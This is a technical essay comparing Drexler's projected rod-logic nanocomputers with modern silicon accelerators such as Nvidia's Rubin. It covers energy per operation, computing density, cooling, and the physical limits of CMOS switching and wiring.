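A design that used other simple gates as well as NANDs would need fewer gates. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) counts a full adder as seven gates and a selector as three. At those counts, the total is about 2,400, and the difference from the NAND-only total is too small to matter here.

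If one rod-logic gate replaces each NAND gate, the energy is

3,300 gates × 6 × 10^-23 joules ≈ 2 × 10^-19 joules per multiply-add

This figure assumes one register per hundred gates, as in the benchmark, which amounts to 33 erased bits. Erasing both inputs and the old total would bring that to 64 bits and raise the energy to about 3 × 10^-19 joules.

The same arithmetic provides a conversion between the three units. The 64-bit row uses the 35,000 gates of a 64-bit multiply-add.

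| Operation | Gate operations | Energy in rod logic |
|---|---|---|
| One NAND gate operation | 1 | 6 × 10^-23 J |
| One 16-bit FLOP (half a multiply-add) | 1,700 | 1 × 10^-19 J |
| One 64-bit FLOP | 17,500 | 1 × 10^-18 J |
| One benchmark instruction | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^-17 J |

Rubin uses about 10^-12 joules for a 16-bit multiply-add. That is 5 million times the 2 × 10^-19 joules projected for a nanomechanical computer, a gap of 6.7 orders of magnitude. The Alpha had no 16-bit floating-point mode, so it would have used its 64-bit circuits and 3 × 10^-7 joules for the same operation. The gap in 1992 was therefore 12.2 orders of magnitude, and electronics has since closed 5.5 of them, or 45 percent.

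Some 1992 chips would have started closer to the nanomechanical projection than the Alpha did. Signal processors already had dedicated 16-bit multiply-add circuits, though for fixed-point numbers. If such a chip was ten times as efficient as the Alpha at this task, chips have closed 40 percent of the gap since then.

Repeating the comparison at 64 bits excludes any gains from lower precision. Rod logic would need about 2 × 10^-18 joules and the LX2 needs 2.3 × 10^-11, a gap of 7.0 orders of magnitude. The Alpha's gap was 11.2 orders, so 37 percent of it has closed, measured in orders of magnitude.

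### What the rod-logic multiplier leaves out

The gap of 6.7 orders of magnitude comes from comparing a bare arithmetic unit with a complete chip, which exaggerates the chip's disadvantage. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for the logic of one 16-bit FLOP, so the arithmetic in a multiply-add, which is two FLOPs, takes about 3 × 10^-13 joules. If we count only that energy for the chip, the gap is 6.2 orders of magnitude.

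This also roughly agrees with the gate comparison. If 10 percent of 3,300 CMOS gates switch, at 490 attojoules each, they use 1.6 × 10^-13 joules in total. The two figures come from different sources and differ by less than a factor of two.

The opposite correction adds an accelerator's overhead to the rod logic. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it performs per cycle. A multiply-add therefore occupies the equivalent of 74,000 gates, over 20 times what the arithmetic needs. This overstates the overhead, because some of those transistors serve other number formats. A rod-logic copy of the H100 would use 4.4 × 10^-18 joules per multiply-add, and the real H100 uses 5.5 orders of magnitude more.

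The benchmark allows about three rod movements per cycle, but a multiply-add built from simple adders has to pass carries through dozens of gates in turn. The machine could hold every rod in place until the answer emerged, which would make each unit slow, or it could split the work into stages separated by registers. Ten stages that each erased 60 bits would add 1.7 × 10^-18 joules and cut the gap from 6.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude.

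If the benchmark's losses per gate are right, a rod-logic accelerator would be an estimated 5.5 to 6.7 orders of magnitude more efficient than the best chips of 2026. Relative to the same range of designs, electronics has achieved 45 to 50 percent of the gain available since 1992.

### Why counting instructions flatters electronics

Counting an instruction as a FLOP gives 58 percent for the same chips. Both calculations use the same gain of 5.5 orders of magnitude from the Alpha to Rubin, so the percentages differ only because the targets do.

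The Alpha and the benchmark are both general-purpose processors. Silicon has since gained from specialised circuits and lower precision. These techniques need no new physics, and a designer of molecular machines could use both. A benchmark instruction uses a million gate operations and a 16-bit FLOP needs about 1,700, so a rod-logic machine built only for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic could use up to 600 times less energy per operation. Comparing specialised silicon with the unchanged 1992 benchmark therefore understates the remaining gap by as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude.

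The effect is large in supercomputers too. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red with Frontier, the leading machine of 2022, and find that efficiency rose about 41,600-fold in 25 years. They attribute a factor of 200 to the devices and 208 to the architecture. Both machines did 64-bit arithmetic, so lower precision does not explain any of the gain. The architectural factor is the total gain divided by the improvement in the smallest gate, so it also includes any change in the energy used by the wires. Even so, roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from better use of the gates.

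The gap of four orders of magnitude found by counting instructions therefore doesn't measure how much more efficient an AI accelerator could become, because it compares a specialised silicon chip with an unspecialised molecular one.

### If the rods are worse than Drexler calculated

Every gap above depends on the benchmark. Critics of the friction estimate think the gates could lose 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

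If gate losses were 100 times higher, Rubin would be within a factor of about 370 of the benchmark on the instruction count, and electronics would have achieved 68 percent of the projected gain. If losses were 1,000 times higher, Rubin would be within a factor of 40, and electronics would have achieved 78 percent of the gain.

The multiply-add comparison holds up better. With gate losses 1,000 times higher, 3,300 rod-logic gates would use 4.4 × 10^-17 joules, still about 23,000 times less than Rubin. The gap would be 4.4 orders of magnitude, and the share closed would be 56 percent. Adding the H100's overhead would cut the gap to about three orders. So silicon has not overtaken rod logic even on the critics' numbers, although that margin is small for a machine that nobody knows how to build.

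Merkle's suggestion of slower, nearly reversible operation would instead raise the target. At 10^18 instructions per joule, the gap on the instruction count would be 5.7 orders of magnitude, and electronics would have closed 49 percent of it.

### The relay of 1986

Drexler's earlier target was much easier to meet. The relay in *Engines of Creation* would use less than 100 electron-volts per operation and switch at less than 0.1 volt.

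A transistor on its own has met the energy target. The smallest gate Frank and Edwards consider used about 6,200 electron-volts in 1997 and 31 in 2022. At the average rate of improvement between those dates, it would have fallen below 100 electron-volts around 2016, thirty years after the book.

A gate in a real circuit, including its wires, used about 3,100 electron-volts in 2022, and Frank and Edwards expect typical logic signals to level off at about 1,250 around 2030. They also calculate a case in which a wired gate uses about 61 electron-volts, but it runs very slowly, at a voltage too low to turn its transistors fully on. They warn that thermal noise could cause errors at that level.

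Which reading is right depends on whether Drexler's 100 electron-volts covered the relay alone or also its connections. The figure describes a single device, so it more naturally covers the relay alone, and in that case silicon has achieved what the book projected.

The voltage target of 0.1 volt is harder to meet. Modern chips run at about 0.65 volts, down from 5 in 1986. At room temperature, a transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, because heat lifts some electrons over the barrier that should stop them. A swing of 0.1 volt would therefore change the current less than fiftyfold, leaving far too much leakage.

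A mechanical relay avoids this because a physical gap interrupts the current. Yole Group's *Micrometer scale mechanical switches work at just 50 millivolts* describes relays that work at half Drexler's voltage and that engineers have combined into several types of logic gate. A molecular coating keeps their contacts from sticking. The contacts have to squeeze the coating before they conduct, so these relays switch slightly less abruptly than uncoated ones.

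These relays are micrometres across, far larger than Drexler's. At 50 millivolts, a relay and its wiring would need a combined capacitance below about 13 femtofarads to stay under 100 electron-volts. That is the capacitance of 64 microns of ordinary on-chip wire, and a relay in a circuit of any size could quickly exceed it. So transistors have met the energy target and relays the voltage target, but the two devices are very different and neither clearly meets both.

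### The gaps side by side

The table gives the gaps in orders of magnitude. The 1992 rows use the benchmark as designed. The relay rows start from a 1986 chip with 1.5-micron features running at 5 volts, scaled from the 1997 gate as before.

| Comparison | Starting year | Gap then | Gap now | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction as one FLOP, 16-bit chip today | 1992 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 58% |
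| One instruction as one FLOP, 64-bit chip today | 1992 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 44% |
| One gate switching, with its wires | 1992 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 27% |
| Average gate per cycle, whole chip | 1992 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 46% |
| 16-bit multiply-add, bare rod-logic unit | 1992 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 45% |
| 16-bit multiply-add, rod logic with an H100's overhead | 1992 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 50% |
| 64-bit multiply-add, bare rod-logic unit | 1992 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 37% |
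| Relay's 100 electron-volts, transistors alone | 1986 | 3.2 | None | All |
| Relay's 100 electron-volts, gate with its wires | 1986 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 68% |
| Relay's 0.1 volt | 1986 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 52% |

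## Computing per cubic centimetre and per kilogram

Packed solid, Drexler's benchmark processors would perform 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second in each cubic centimetre and 10^25 in each kilogram. The equivalent figures for a chip depend heavily on how much of the hardware is counted. The circuits are a thin film on a much thicker piece of silicon, which is itself a tiny part of the machine that powers and cools it. For Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which performs 4 petaflops at 16 bits, this choice changes the computing density by eight orders of magnitude.

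### The layer, the die and the rack

HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) describes Rubin as two dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) of about 800 square millimetres each. Together they hold 336 billion transistors. The transistors take up roughly the top 100 nanometres of the silicon, and the wires above them add about 5 microns. The rest of the die, about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, only supports the circuits and conducts their heat.

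NVIDIA's liquid-cooled rack is at the other extreme. It holds 72 of these GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and performs 288 petaflops at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis lists power shelves, busbars, connectors and a chassis among its other parts. Racks of this type are about 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall, and weigh roughly 1.5 tonnes. A 25% error in the volume or weight would change the results by only a tenth of an order of magnitude.

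The table counts one FLOP as one benchmark instruction and uses the density of silicon for everything except the rack. Gaps are in orders of magnitude.

| Boundary | Volume per GPU | FLOPs per second per cm³ | Gap by volume | FLOPs per second per kg | Gap by mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor layer | 0.00016 cm³ | 2.5 × 10^19 | 2.8 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 3.0 |
| Transistors and wires | 0.008 cm³ | 5 × 10^17 | 4.5 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 4.7 |
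| Bare dies | 1.24 cm³ | 3.2 × 10^15 | 6.7 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 6.9 |
| Full rack | 20 litres | 2.0 × 10^11 | 10.9 | 1.9 × 10^14 | 10.7 |

The bare die is the fairest of the three comparisons. Like the benchmark, it is a processor that relies on outside equipment for power, cooling and most of its memory. It gives a gap of about seven orders of magnitude by volume or by mass. Using the transistor layer alone understates the gap, because it leaves out the wires that gates need, while the benchmark's volume includes the rods that carry its signals. The rack includes a power supply, pumps and a case, which the benchmark lacks, so using it overstates the gap.

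Even the die is a partly arbitrary boundary. Memory makers grind their dies down to a thickness of about 50 microns, and doing the same to Rubin would give it fifteen times as much computing per cubic centimetre without making it compute any faster.

The gap between individual gates is wider than the gap in the first row. Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, so at four transistors per gate, each gate covers about 19,000 square nanometres. In a layer 100 nanometres thick, each gate occupies 1.9 million cubic nanometres, which is 5.1 orders of magnitude more than the 16 cubic nanometres of a rod-logic gate. Rubin's faster clock and specialised circuits offset some of this difference by producing about 48 times as many operations per second from each gate. The benchmark's registers and drive system offset some more by bringing its total volume to 64 cubic nanometres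 per gate.

Rintamaki's review gives a much smaller size difference between rod-logic gates and modern ones. Rintamaki models a modern gate as a cube 24 nanometres on a side, the spacing of the finest wires, and concludes that rod logic would be one to two orders of magnitude smaller. But the volumes in the review differ by about three orders of magnitude, and a real gate covers more than thirty times the area of the cube's face.

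Since 1992, electronics has closed 49 percent of the gap to the projected density for dies and 41 percent for whole machines, measured in orders of magnitude. The Alpha's die had an area of 234 square millimetres and a volume of about 0.16 cubic centimetres, so at its peak of 200 million FLOPs per second it was 13.1 orders of magnitude short of the benchmark. Rubin's dies are 6.7 orders short. A workstation of about 50 litres built around the Alpha was 18.6 orders short, and the Rubin rack is 10.9 orders short.

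Both shares are somewhat below the 58 percent for energy on the same count, but the remaining gap is a factor of about five million for the die, compared with eight thousand for energy. As with energy, silicon compares better at lower precision. At 64 bits, Rubin's dies are 8.8 orders of magnitude short and the share closed is only 33 percent. If molecular machines could specialise as GPUs have, the 16-bit gap would widen by up to 2.8 orders of magnitude.

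### The 386 at 2026 density

*Engines of Creation* claims that the equivalent of a microprocessor would fit in 0.0003 cubic micron. For comparison, Intel's 386, a chip of the time, had 275,000 transistors on a die of about 104 square millimetres. At Rubin's transistor density, the 386 would cover 0.0013 square millimetres, a square about 36 microns on a side, narrower than most human hairs.

Including its wires, the shrunken 386 would occupy about 6,600 cubic microns, which is 22 million times Drexler's figure (7.3 orders of magnitude). The original chip, measured the same way, was 12.2 orders of magnitude larger than Drexler's figure, so forty years of shrinking have closed 40 percent of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Counting the full thickness of the silicon would raise today's gap to 9.5 orders.

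This comparison slightly overstates the density of silicon logic, because Rubin's average density includes memory cells, which pack more tightly than logic. But the 1986 figure was also too optimistic for a processor as complex as the 386. The 386's transistors are equivalent to about 69,000 gates, which would take up 0.0011 cubic micron in rod logic, or 0.0044 cubic micron with the benchmark's allowance for registers and drive. The gap between silicon and this more realistic target is 6.2 orders of magnitude.

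### Why chips are flat

Chipmakers have shrunk transistors in two dimensions but made much less use of the third, partly because a second layer of transistors is hard to manufacture. A good transistor needs a nearly perfect silicon crystal. The wafer provides one for the first layer, but a second layer would need another on top of the finished wiring. Some of the usual steps for making transistors reach about 1,000 °C, but the copper wiring underneath would start to degrade above about 400 °C.

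Heat is the more fundamental obstacle. *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers* (Frank and Knight, 1997) starts from the fact that a computer's heat must leave through its surface. If every operation releases a fixed minimum of heat, the number of operations per second can grow only as fast as the surface area. Doubling the width of a cube multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so beyond some thickness, extra layers of circuits don't make the computer faster.

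A machine whose heat per operation falls as it slows down can make better use of the third dimension, because adding layers raises its total speed even when each layer runs slowly. Frank and Knight calculate that this total speed grows with the width to the power 2.5 instead of 2, so doubling the width multiplies speed by about 5.7.

Chips have already reached the point where heat matters. Frank and Knight wrote in 1997 that ordinary chips could rarely get rid of more than 100 watts per square centimetre. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, writing about a related Nvidia chip, calls exceeding 1 watt per square millimetre, the same figure, infeasible. The Alpha released about 13 watts per square centimetre, which left room for power to rise along with performance, but most of that room is gone.

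Because chips are flat, it is also easy to overlook how much heat their circuits release per unit volume. If all of Rubin's 2.3 kilowatts came from its transistors and wires, they would release about 2.9 × 10^11 watts per cubic metre, nearly a third of the benchmark's 10^12. A solid cubic centimetre of them would produce about 290 kilowatts. Silicon circuits avoid overheating largely because they fill only a tiny fraction of the space around them.

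### What stacking has added

Memory is the main exception to the rule that chips are flat, because nearly all of its cells are idle at any moment. According to NVIDIA, Rubin's 288 gigabytes of main memory come in stacks of 12 dies. Each of the eight stacks holds 36 gigabytes and is about as thick as one ordinary die. Wccftech reports that the memory maker SK Hynix is sampling a 48-gigabyte version.

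Stacked memory now accounts for most of the transistors in an AI computer. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives a total of 220 trillion transistors for the whole rack. The GPUs' stacked memory stores about 166 trillion bits at one transistor per bit, so it must make up about three-quarters of that total.

Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, has gone further with stacking. Manufacturers build more than 300 layers of cells on a single wafer, using a form of silicon that does not need to be a perfect crystal. The layers hold over 1,000 bits per cubic micron, compared with about 3 in Rubin's memory stacks.

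Freitas estimates that mechanical memory could store about 10^7 bits per cubic micron in blocks of register rods and 10^10 on a spooled molecular tape. Flash is about four orders of magnitude less dense than the rods, and Rubin's memory about 6.5. The tape estimate is more believable because DNA already stores around 10^9 bits per cubic micron, though cells read it slowly.

Stacking has done much less for logic. Each of the newest transistors contains several thin sheets of silicon, one above another, which improve the transistor but do not add more transistors. AMD places arithmetic dies on top of dies that handle memory and communication, which gives two layers of working circuits. Laboratories have also built pairs with the n-type transistor directly above the p-type, but products in 2026 do not use them. Such pairs would at best halve the area of a gate, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude.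 Heat and the need for good crystals largely explain why logic has two layers and flash has 300.

### Ice in the coolant

Rod logic would have the same problem, only worse. A single benchmark processor can easily shed its 60 nanowatts of heat, but a solid cubic centimetre of them would release about a megawatt and quickly destroy itself. Drexler knew that such power densities do not scale up. *Nanosystems*, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy*, gives a similar warning about molecular motors: cooling presumably rules out running a cubic metre of them continuously at full power density.

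Drexler's solution was to run coolant through the machinery in channels that branch repeatedly, like blood vessels. Freitas gives the rule for wasting the least pumping energy, known as Murray's law. When a channel of radius R splits into N equal branches of radius r,

R³ = N × r³

When a channel splits in two, each branch is 79 percent as wide as its parent. After thirty splits, a billion channels carry the flow, each about a thousandth as wide as the pipe that feeds them. The combined cross-section grows by 26 percent at each split, so the coolant slows as it approaches the narrowest channels, where friction with the walls is greatest.

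The coolant is a slurry of tiny capsules of ice in a light hydrocarbon such as pentane. The ice absorbs heat by melting, which keeps the coolant at 0 °C. Freitas gives a figure of 306 joules absorbed per cubic centimetre of ice, compared with 42 for water that warms by 10 degrees. Boiling water would absorb about seven times as much as melting ice, but the steam would need far more space.

More ice gives more cooling but thickens the fluid. According to the formula Rintamaki quotes, a slurry that is 40 percent ice by volume is 3.6 times as viscous as the liquid alone. It is still slightly less viscous than water, and it absorbs 120 joules per cubic centimetre.

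Removing the 10^5 watts that *Nanosystems* allows for a cubic centimetre takes about 830 cubic centimetres of slurry per second. If the slurry entered through one whole face of the cube, it would have to move at 8.3 metres per second, far below the speed of sound that Freitas mentions for the coolant. Feeding it through half the face, to leave room for the return flow, would double the speed.

Moving enough coolant in and out of the block is difficult, and it gets harder as the block grows. Getting heat from the machinery into the coolant looks easier. If the coolant channels are 10 microns apart and the machinery between them conducts heat a hundredth as well as solid diamond, then at 10^5 watts per cubic centimetre the hottest point would be less than a tenth of a degree warmer than the channel walls.

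With 10^5 watts of cooling, benchmark processors could fill only about a tenth of the cube. Frank and Knight read the same part of *Nanosystems* more cautiously, as a design that should remove at least 10 kilowatts per square centimetre from a block up to a centimetre thick. On that reading, only 10^4 watts of cooling is assured, and the processors would fill about one percent of the cube.

### The best cooling engineers have measured

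Real chips have been cooled at rates closer to Drexler's figures than one might expect. Researchers at IBM in Zurich squirted water onto the back of a chip from up to 50,000 tiny nozzles and drew it off through branching channels. FrostyTech reports that they removed up to 370 watts per square centimetre. The return channels follow the same general idea as Drexler's but are much larger.

Cooling works better still when the channels are inside the chip, because heat does not have to cross the joint between the chip and a separate metal plate. Purdue University's *Purdue develops ‘intrachip’ micro-cooling system for high-performance radar, supercomputers* (2017) describes such channels, a few microns wide. In 2020, engineers at EPFL in Lausanne reported removing about 1,700 watts per square centimetre with water channels built into a power-electronics chip.

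If engineers could stack such chips one millimetre apart and supply each with its full flow, the water would remove about 17 kilowatts from every cubic centimetre. That is above Frank and Knight's lower figure and about a sixth of 10^5 watts, a small gap compared with any of the gaps between projected and real circuits. Nobody has built a cube like this, and distributing water to all the layers would be much harder than cooling one chip in a laboratory.

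Commercial machines are far behind the laboratory. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* puts the Vera Rubin rack's power at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts. At the upper figure, the rack releases only 0.16 watts per cubic centimetre, but even that requires liquid cooling because air carries so little heat. Bruno Michel of IBM told Scientific American that an advanced supercomputer would need a few cubic kilometres of air per day. The rack's GPU dies occupy about 90 cubic centimetres, one part in 16,000 of its volume.

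### The sugar cube

The best-known density figure comes from the cooled block. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which argues that advanced civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulated minds. To set a lower bound on these civilisations' computing power, Bostrom cites Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, "excluding cooling and power supply", that could execute 10^21 instructions per second. An earlier version of the paper gives Drexler's 1992 book as the source.

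The figure matches the one for the compact parallel computer in the opening list of *Nanosystems*. That computer would release 10^5 watts, the most the coolant can remove.

Bostrom's qualification is right but easy to misunderstand, because the cube does contain coolant channels. Without them, it could hold enough processors for 1.6 × 10^22 instructions per second, but only until it overheated. The cube doesn't include the equipment that supplies 100 kilowatts, pumps the slurry and freezes it again. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 10 kilowatts to move that much heat from 0 °C to a room at 27 °C. George Dvorsky dropped the qualification when he retold the argument in 2009, which makes the machine sound as if it could run without outside equipment.

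A nanomechanical computer the size of a sugar cube, giving off 100 kilowatts, would produce about half as much heat as the whole Rubin rack. If its support equipment took up half a rack, the complete system would perform about 1.4 × 10^15 instructions per second per cubic centimetre, about 7,000 times as many as the Rubin rack. Counting the support equipment therefore reduces the cube's apparent advantage by nearly six orders of magnitude.

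### Density as efficiency times cooling

The factor of 7,000 is close to the energy gap between the benchmark and Rubin, and for a simple reason. A machine that runs continuously can compute only as fast as it can get rid of its heat, so

operations per second per cm³ = operations per joule × watts removed per cm³

The table applies this to several cases. Its GPU figures are based on the assumptions that the dies use all the power and that the package, memory and cold plate (the metal block that carries the coolant) together fill about 200 cubic centimetres.

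| System | Operations per joule | Watts per cm³ | Operations per second per cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin rack | 1.3 × 10^12 | 0.16 | 2.0 × 10^11 |
| Rubin package with cold plate | 1.7 × 10^12 | 12 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Rubin dies | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1,900 | 3.2 × 10^15 |
| Rubin's efficiency with Drexler's cooling | 1.7 × 10^12 | 100,000 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| Benchmark processors with the rack's cooling | 1.7 × 10^16 | 0.16 | 2.7 × 10^15 |
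| Drexler's cooled block | 10^16 | 100,000 | 10^21 |

The package with its cold plate is the closest real equivalent of the cooled block, since both include coolant channels but not the pumps or power supply. The gap between them is 7.7 orders of magnitude, of which 3.8 come from efficiency and 3.9 from cooling. The gap between the rack and the cooled block is 9.7 orders, of which 5.8 come from cooling.

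For a large computer, the small size of the rods therefore matters much less than their efficiency. If a data centre replaced the chips in a Rubin rack with benchmark processors and kept its 230 kilowatts of power and cooling, the rack would perform about 4 × 10^21 instructions per second, some 14,000 times as many operations as it does now. The processors would take up only a quarter of a cubic centimetre, so making them ten times smaller would make little difference. Small size would still matter for Freitas's medical robots. It would also matter for programs whose parts must exchange signals constantly, because light takes about 7 nanoseconds to travel the height of a rack but only 0.03 nanoseconds to cross a centimetre.

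Under the formula, doubts about friction also apply to computing density. If gates lose 100 times as much energy as Drexler calculated, the cooled block performs about 7 × 10^19 instructions per second, and if they lose 1,000 times as much, about 8 × 10^18. The famous figure would then be too high by a factor of 14 or 120, respectively, though the computing density would still be far higher than that of anything made of silicon.

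If processors are efficient enough, heat no longer limits how much computing a cubic centimetre can do. Merkle suggested that slow, nearly reversible machines could perform 10^18 instructions per joule. At that efficiency, 10^5 watts would be enough for 10^23 instructions per second, but the processors needed would not fit in a cubic centimetre. A solid cubic centimetre of them running at about 30 megahertz would perform roughly 5 × 10^20 instructions per second, half the sugar cube's figure, and release only about 500 watts.

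## Where a chip's energy goes and how much further CMOS can go

Every signal inside a CMOS chip is a voltage on a piece of metal, so changing a signal means moving electric charge. Moving that charge accounts for most of the energy an operation uses today. The energy it requires also limits how far ordinary silicon can close the remaining gap with the nanomechanical projections.

### The energy of charging a wire

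A node is a wire together with the control terminals of the transistors it feeds. To raise a node of capacitance C to the supply voltage V, the supply has to deliver a charge of C × V. All of that charge leaves the supply at the full voltage, so

energy delivered = charge × voltage = CV²

The node stores only half of this, because its own voltage climbs from 0 to V as it fills and averages V/2. The other half heats the transistor, whatever its resistance R. The current starts at V/R and decays as e^(-t/RC), so the heat is

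∫ I²R dt = (V²/R) × (RC/2) = ½CV²

The resistance cancels, because a transistor with less of it passes a larger current for a shorter time. With the stored half, which is lost when the node drops back to 0, one full cycle uses CV². (Raising the supply voltage gradually would avoid most of the loss, which is the idea behind adiabatic switching.)

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates the capacitance of one of the newest transistors at about 64 attofarads (64 × 10^-18 farads). Charging it to 0.7 volts, a typical supply voltage today, takes only about 280 electrons, and the energy CV² is 31 attojoules. With stray capacitance included, the energy is 30 to 50 attojoules, or 7,000 to 12,000 kT.

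The wires connecting a chip's transistors have a capacitance of about 200 attofarads per micron, so charging a third of a micron of wire takes as much energy as charging the transistor it controls.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Lowering the supply voltage from 5 volts to 0.7 cut CV² by a factor of 51 with no change in capacitance. Another such reduction would save more energy than anything else a chip designer could do, but transistors turn off too gradually to allow it.

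The number of electrons with enough thermal energy to leak across a transistor's barrier falls as e^(-qV/kT), where q is the charge of an electron and V is the voltage that raises the barrier. Cutting the leakage tenfold therefore takes at least

(kT/q) × ln 10 = 26 millivolts × 2.3 = 60 millivolts

at room temperature. Better materials cannot improve on this for any switch that works by raising a barrier against single electrons.

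The supply voltage has to cover both the swing that shuts the transistor off and the extra voltage that makes it conduct well when on. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.2 volts for the first and 0.3 volts for the second, which gives a practical minimum of 0.5 volts. If that is right, the supply voltage can fall by only about another factor of two.

Circuits can run at lower voltages, but more slowly. Below a certain point, each operation takes so long that lowering the voltage further adds more leakage energy than it saves in CV². In one analysis, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers uses the least total energy at about 0.2 volts, where its switching energy would be roughly a twelfth of what it is at 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum for a working CMOS gate is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage the on current is only four times the off current, and Ho and colleagues doubt that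 anyone could build complex logic with such a small difference.

In the early 2000s, the industry projected that leakage would overtake switching power within the decade. Leakage had already grown from about 0.01 percent of switching power in transistors with one-micron features to about 10 percent at 100 nanometres. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of a leaky older type would waste 520 watts through leakage alone, which is most of an H100's power budget.

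Engineers avoided this by changing the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, the control terminal wraps around three sides of a thin fin of silicon, which gives it much better control of the current. The same calculation with FinFETs gives a hundredth of a watt of leakage. Leakage is therefore a small part of the total power in this calculation, but it still determines the voltage, because lowering the barrier would make leakage rise again.

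### Wires that do not get cheaper

When a chipmaker shrinks a transistor, its capacitance falls. A wire takes less energy to charge only if it gets shorter, because its capacitance per unit length depends on the proportions of the wire and its surroundings, not on their size. Ho and colleagues found the same 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 edition projected no change over the next 15 years.

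Each way of lowering wire capacitance has a drawback. Thinner wires slow signals down because their resistance rises faster than their capacitance falls. Wider gaps between wires make the chip bigger and the wires longer. Replacing the glass between wires with a better insulator could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of about four, since glass has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1, and many of the better insulators are too brittle to survive manufacturing.

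The energy needed to move data follows from the wire's capacitance. In a random stream of bits, only one bit in four switches the wire from 0 to 1 and draws a new charge. At 0.7 volts, sending a bit along a millimetre of wire therefore takes about 25 femtojoules (25 × 10^-15 joules) on average, and sending a 16-bit number takes about 400. One of Rubin's dies is about 28 millimetres across, so moving a 16-bit number across it takes about 11 picojoules (11 × 10^-12 joules).

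### Arithmetic, local memory and distant memory

*The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists the energy of common operations on chips made with a 7-nanometre process. The paper gives memory energy per 64 bits, which the table converts to energy per 16-bit number. HBM is the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator, and DDR is ordinary computer memory on separate modules.

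| Operation | Energy in picojoules | Relative to a 16-bit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 0.21 | 1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.31 | 6 |
| Reading 16 bits from a small on-chip memory | 1.9 | 9 |
| Reading 16 bits from HBM2 | 88 | 420 |
| Reading 16 bits from DDR3 or DDR4 | 325 | 1,500 |

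Even an 8-kilobyte on-chip memory uses nine times as much energy to supply a number as a multiplier uses to process it. The energy used to read off-chip memory goes almost entirely into sensing a tiny charge through a long wire, driving the result across the memory die, and sending it over much larger connections to the processor, rather than into storing the bit.

The imbalance has grown with each generation. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre processes, while that of a 64-bit read from DDR memory stayed at about 1,300. HBM has not improved much either. Lemieux and Overton's figure for HBM2 is 5.5 picojoules per bit, and *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models HBM4, the type in Rubin, at 6.2 to 6.7.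 The methods differ, so the small rise may not be real, but a large fall would still be visible.

NVIDIA rates Rubin's memory at 19.2 terabytes per second. At 6.5 picojoules per bit, reading it at full speed would take about a kilowatt, more than 40 percent of the GPU's total power.

General-purpose processors also use a lot of energy to fetch instructions and data. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) estimates that fetching an instruction and its operands takes about 13 picojoules on a 7-nanometre processor, while the 32-bit integer addition itself takes 0.03, so fetching accounts for more than 99 percent of the energy. Matrix circuits spread this overhead over thousands of operations.

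### How much of a real chip's energy is arithmetic

Where a chip's energy goes depends heavily on how busy the chip is. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes an extreme case that the chip startup Exstill measured. Exstill laid out a standard circuit for 8-bit multiply-adds in a 5-nanometre process, simulated it gate by gate on real data, and got 246 femtojoules per multiply-add. A small language model with 1.7 billion parameters needs 3.6 billion multiply-adds to write one token after a long text, so its arithmetic takes 0.89 millijoules.

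They then ran the model on an Nvidia B300, a GPU from the generation before Rubin. With one user, the GPU used 994 millijoules per token, 1,120 times the energy of the arithmetic. With sixteen users sharing the GPU, the energy per token fell to 347 millijoules, still 391 times that of the arithmetic, but each user waited three times as long for a token.

Reading memory explains only part of this. Fetching the model's weights once takes about 90 millijoules at 6.5 picojoules per bit, which is a hundred times the energy of the arithmetic but less than a tenth of the single-user total. The chip also reads its record of the conversation and draws hundreds of watts while it waits. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute more than a millisecond of the 2.15 milliseconds per token to software layers and instruction handling.

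Exstill wants to sell a chip that avoids these losses, and GPUs are least suited to running small models for few users. The company estimates that better-tuned software would cut the ratios by about half. Its chip, which is only a design so far, would keep the whole model on the die and use 3.4 times the energy of the arithmetic for the same model.

At the other extreme, a fully loaded accelerator has very little overhead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts Rubin's power at 2.3 kilowatts, up from an earlier figure of 1.8. This fits NVIDIA's figure of 227 kilowatts for the rack at its highest setting, since 72 GPUs would use 166 kilowatts and leave 61 for everything else. At these two power levels and its rated 8-bit speed, Rubin uses 206 to 263 femtojoules per multiply-add, about the same as Exstill's bare circuit.

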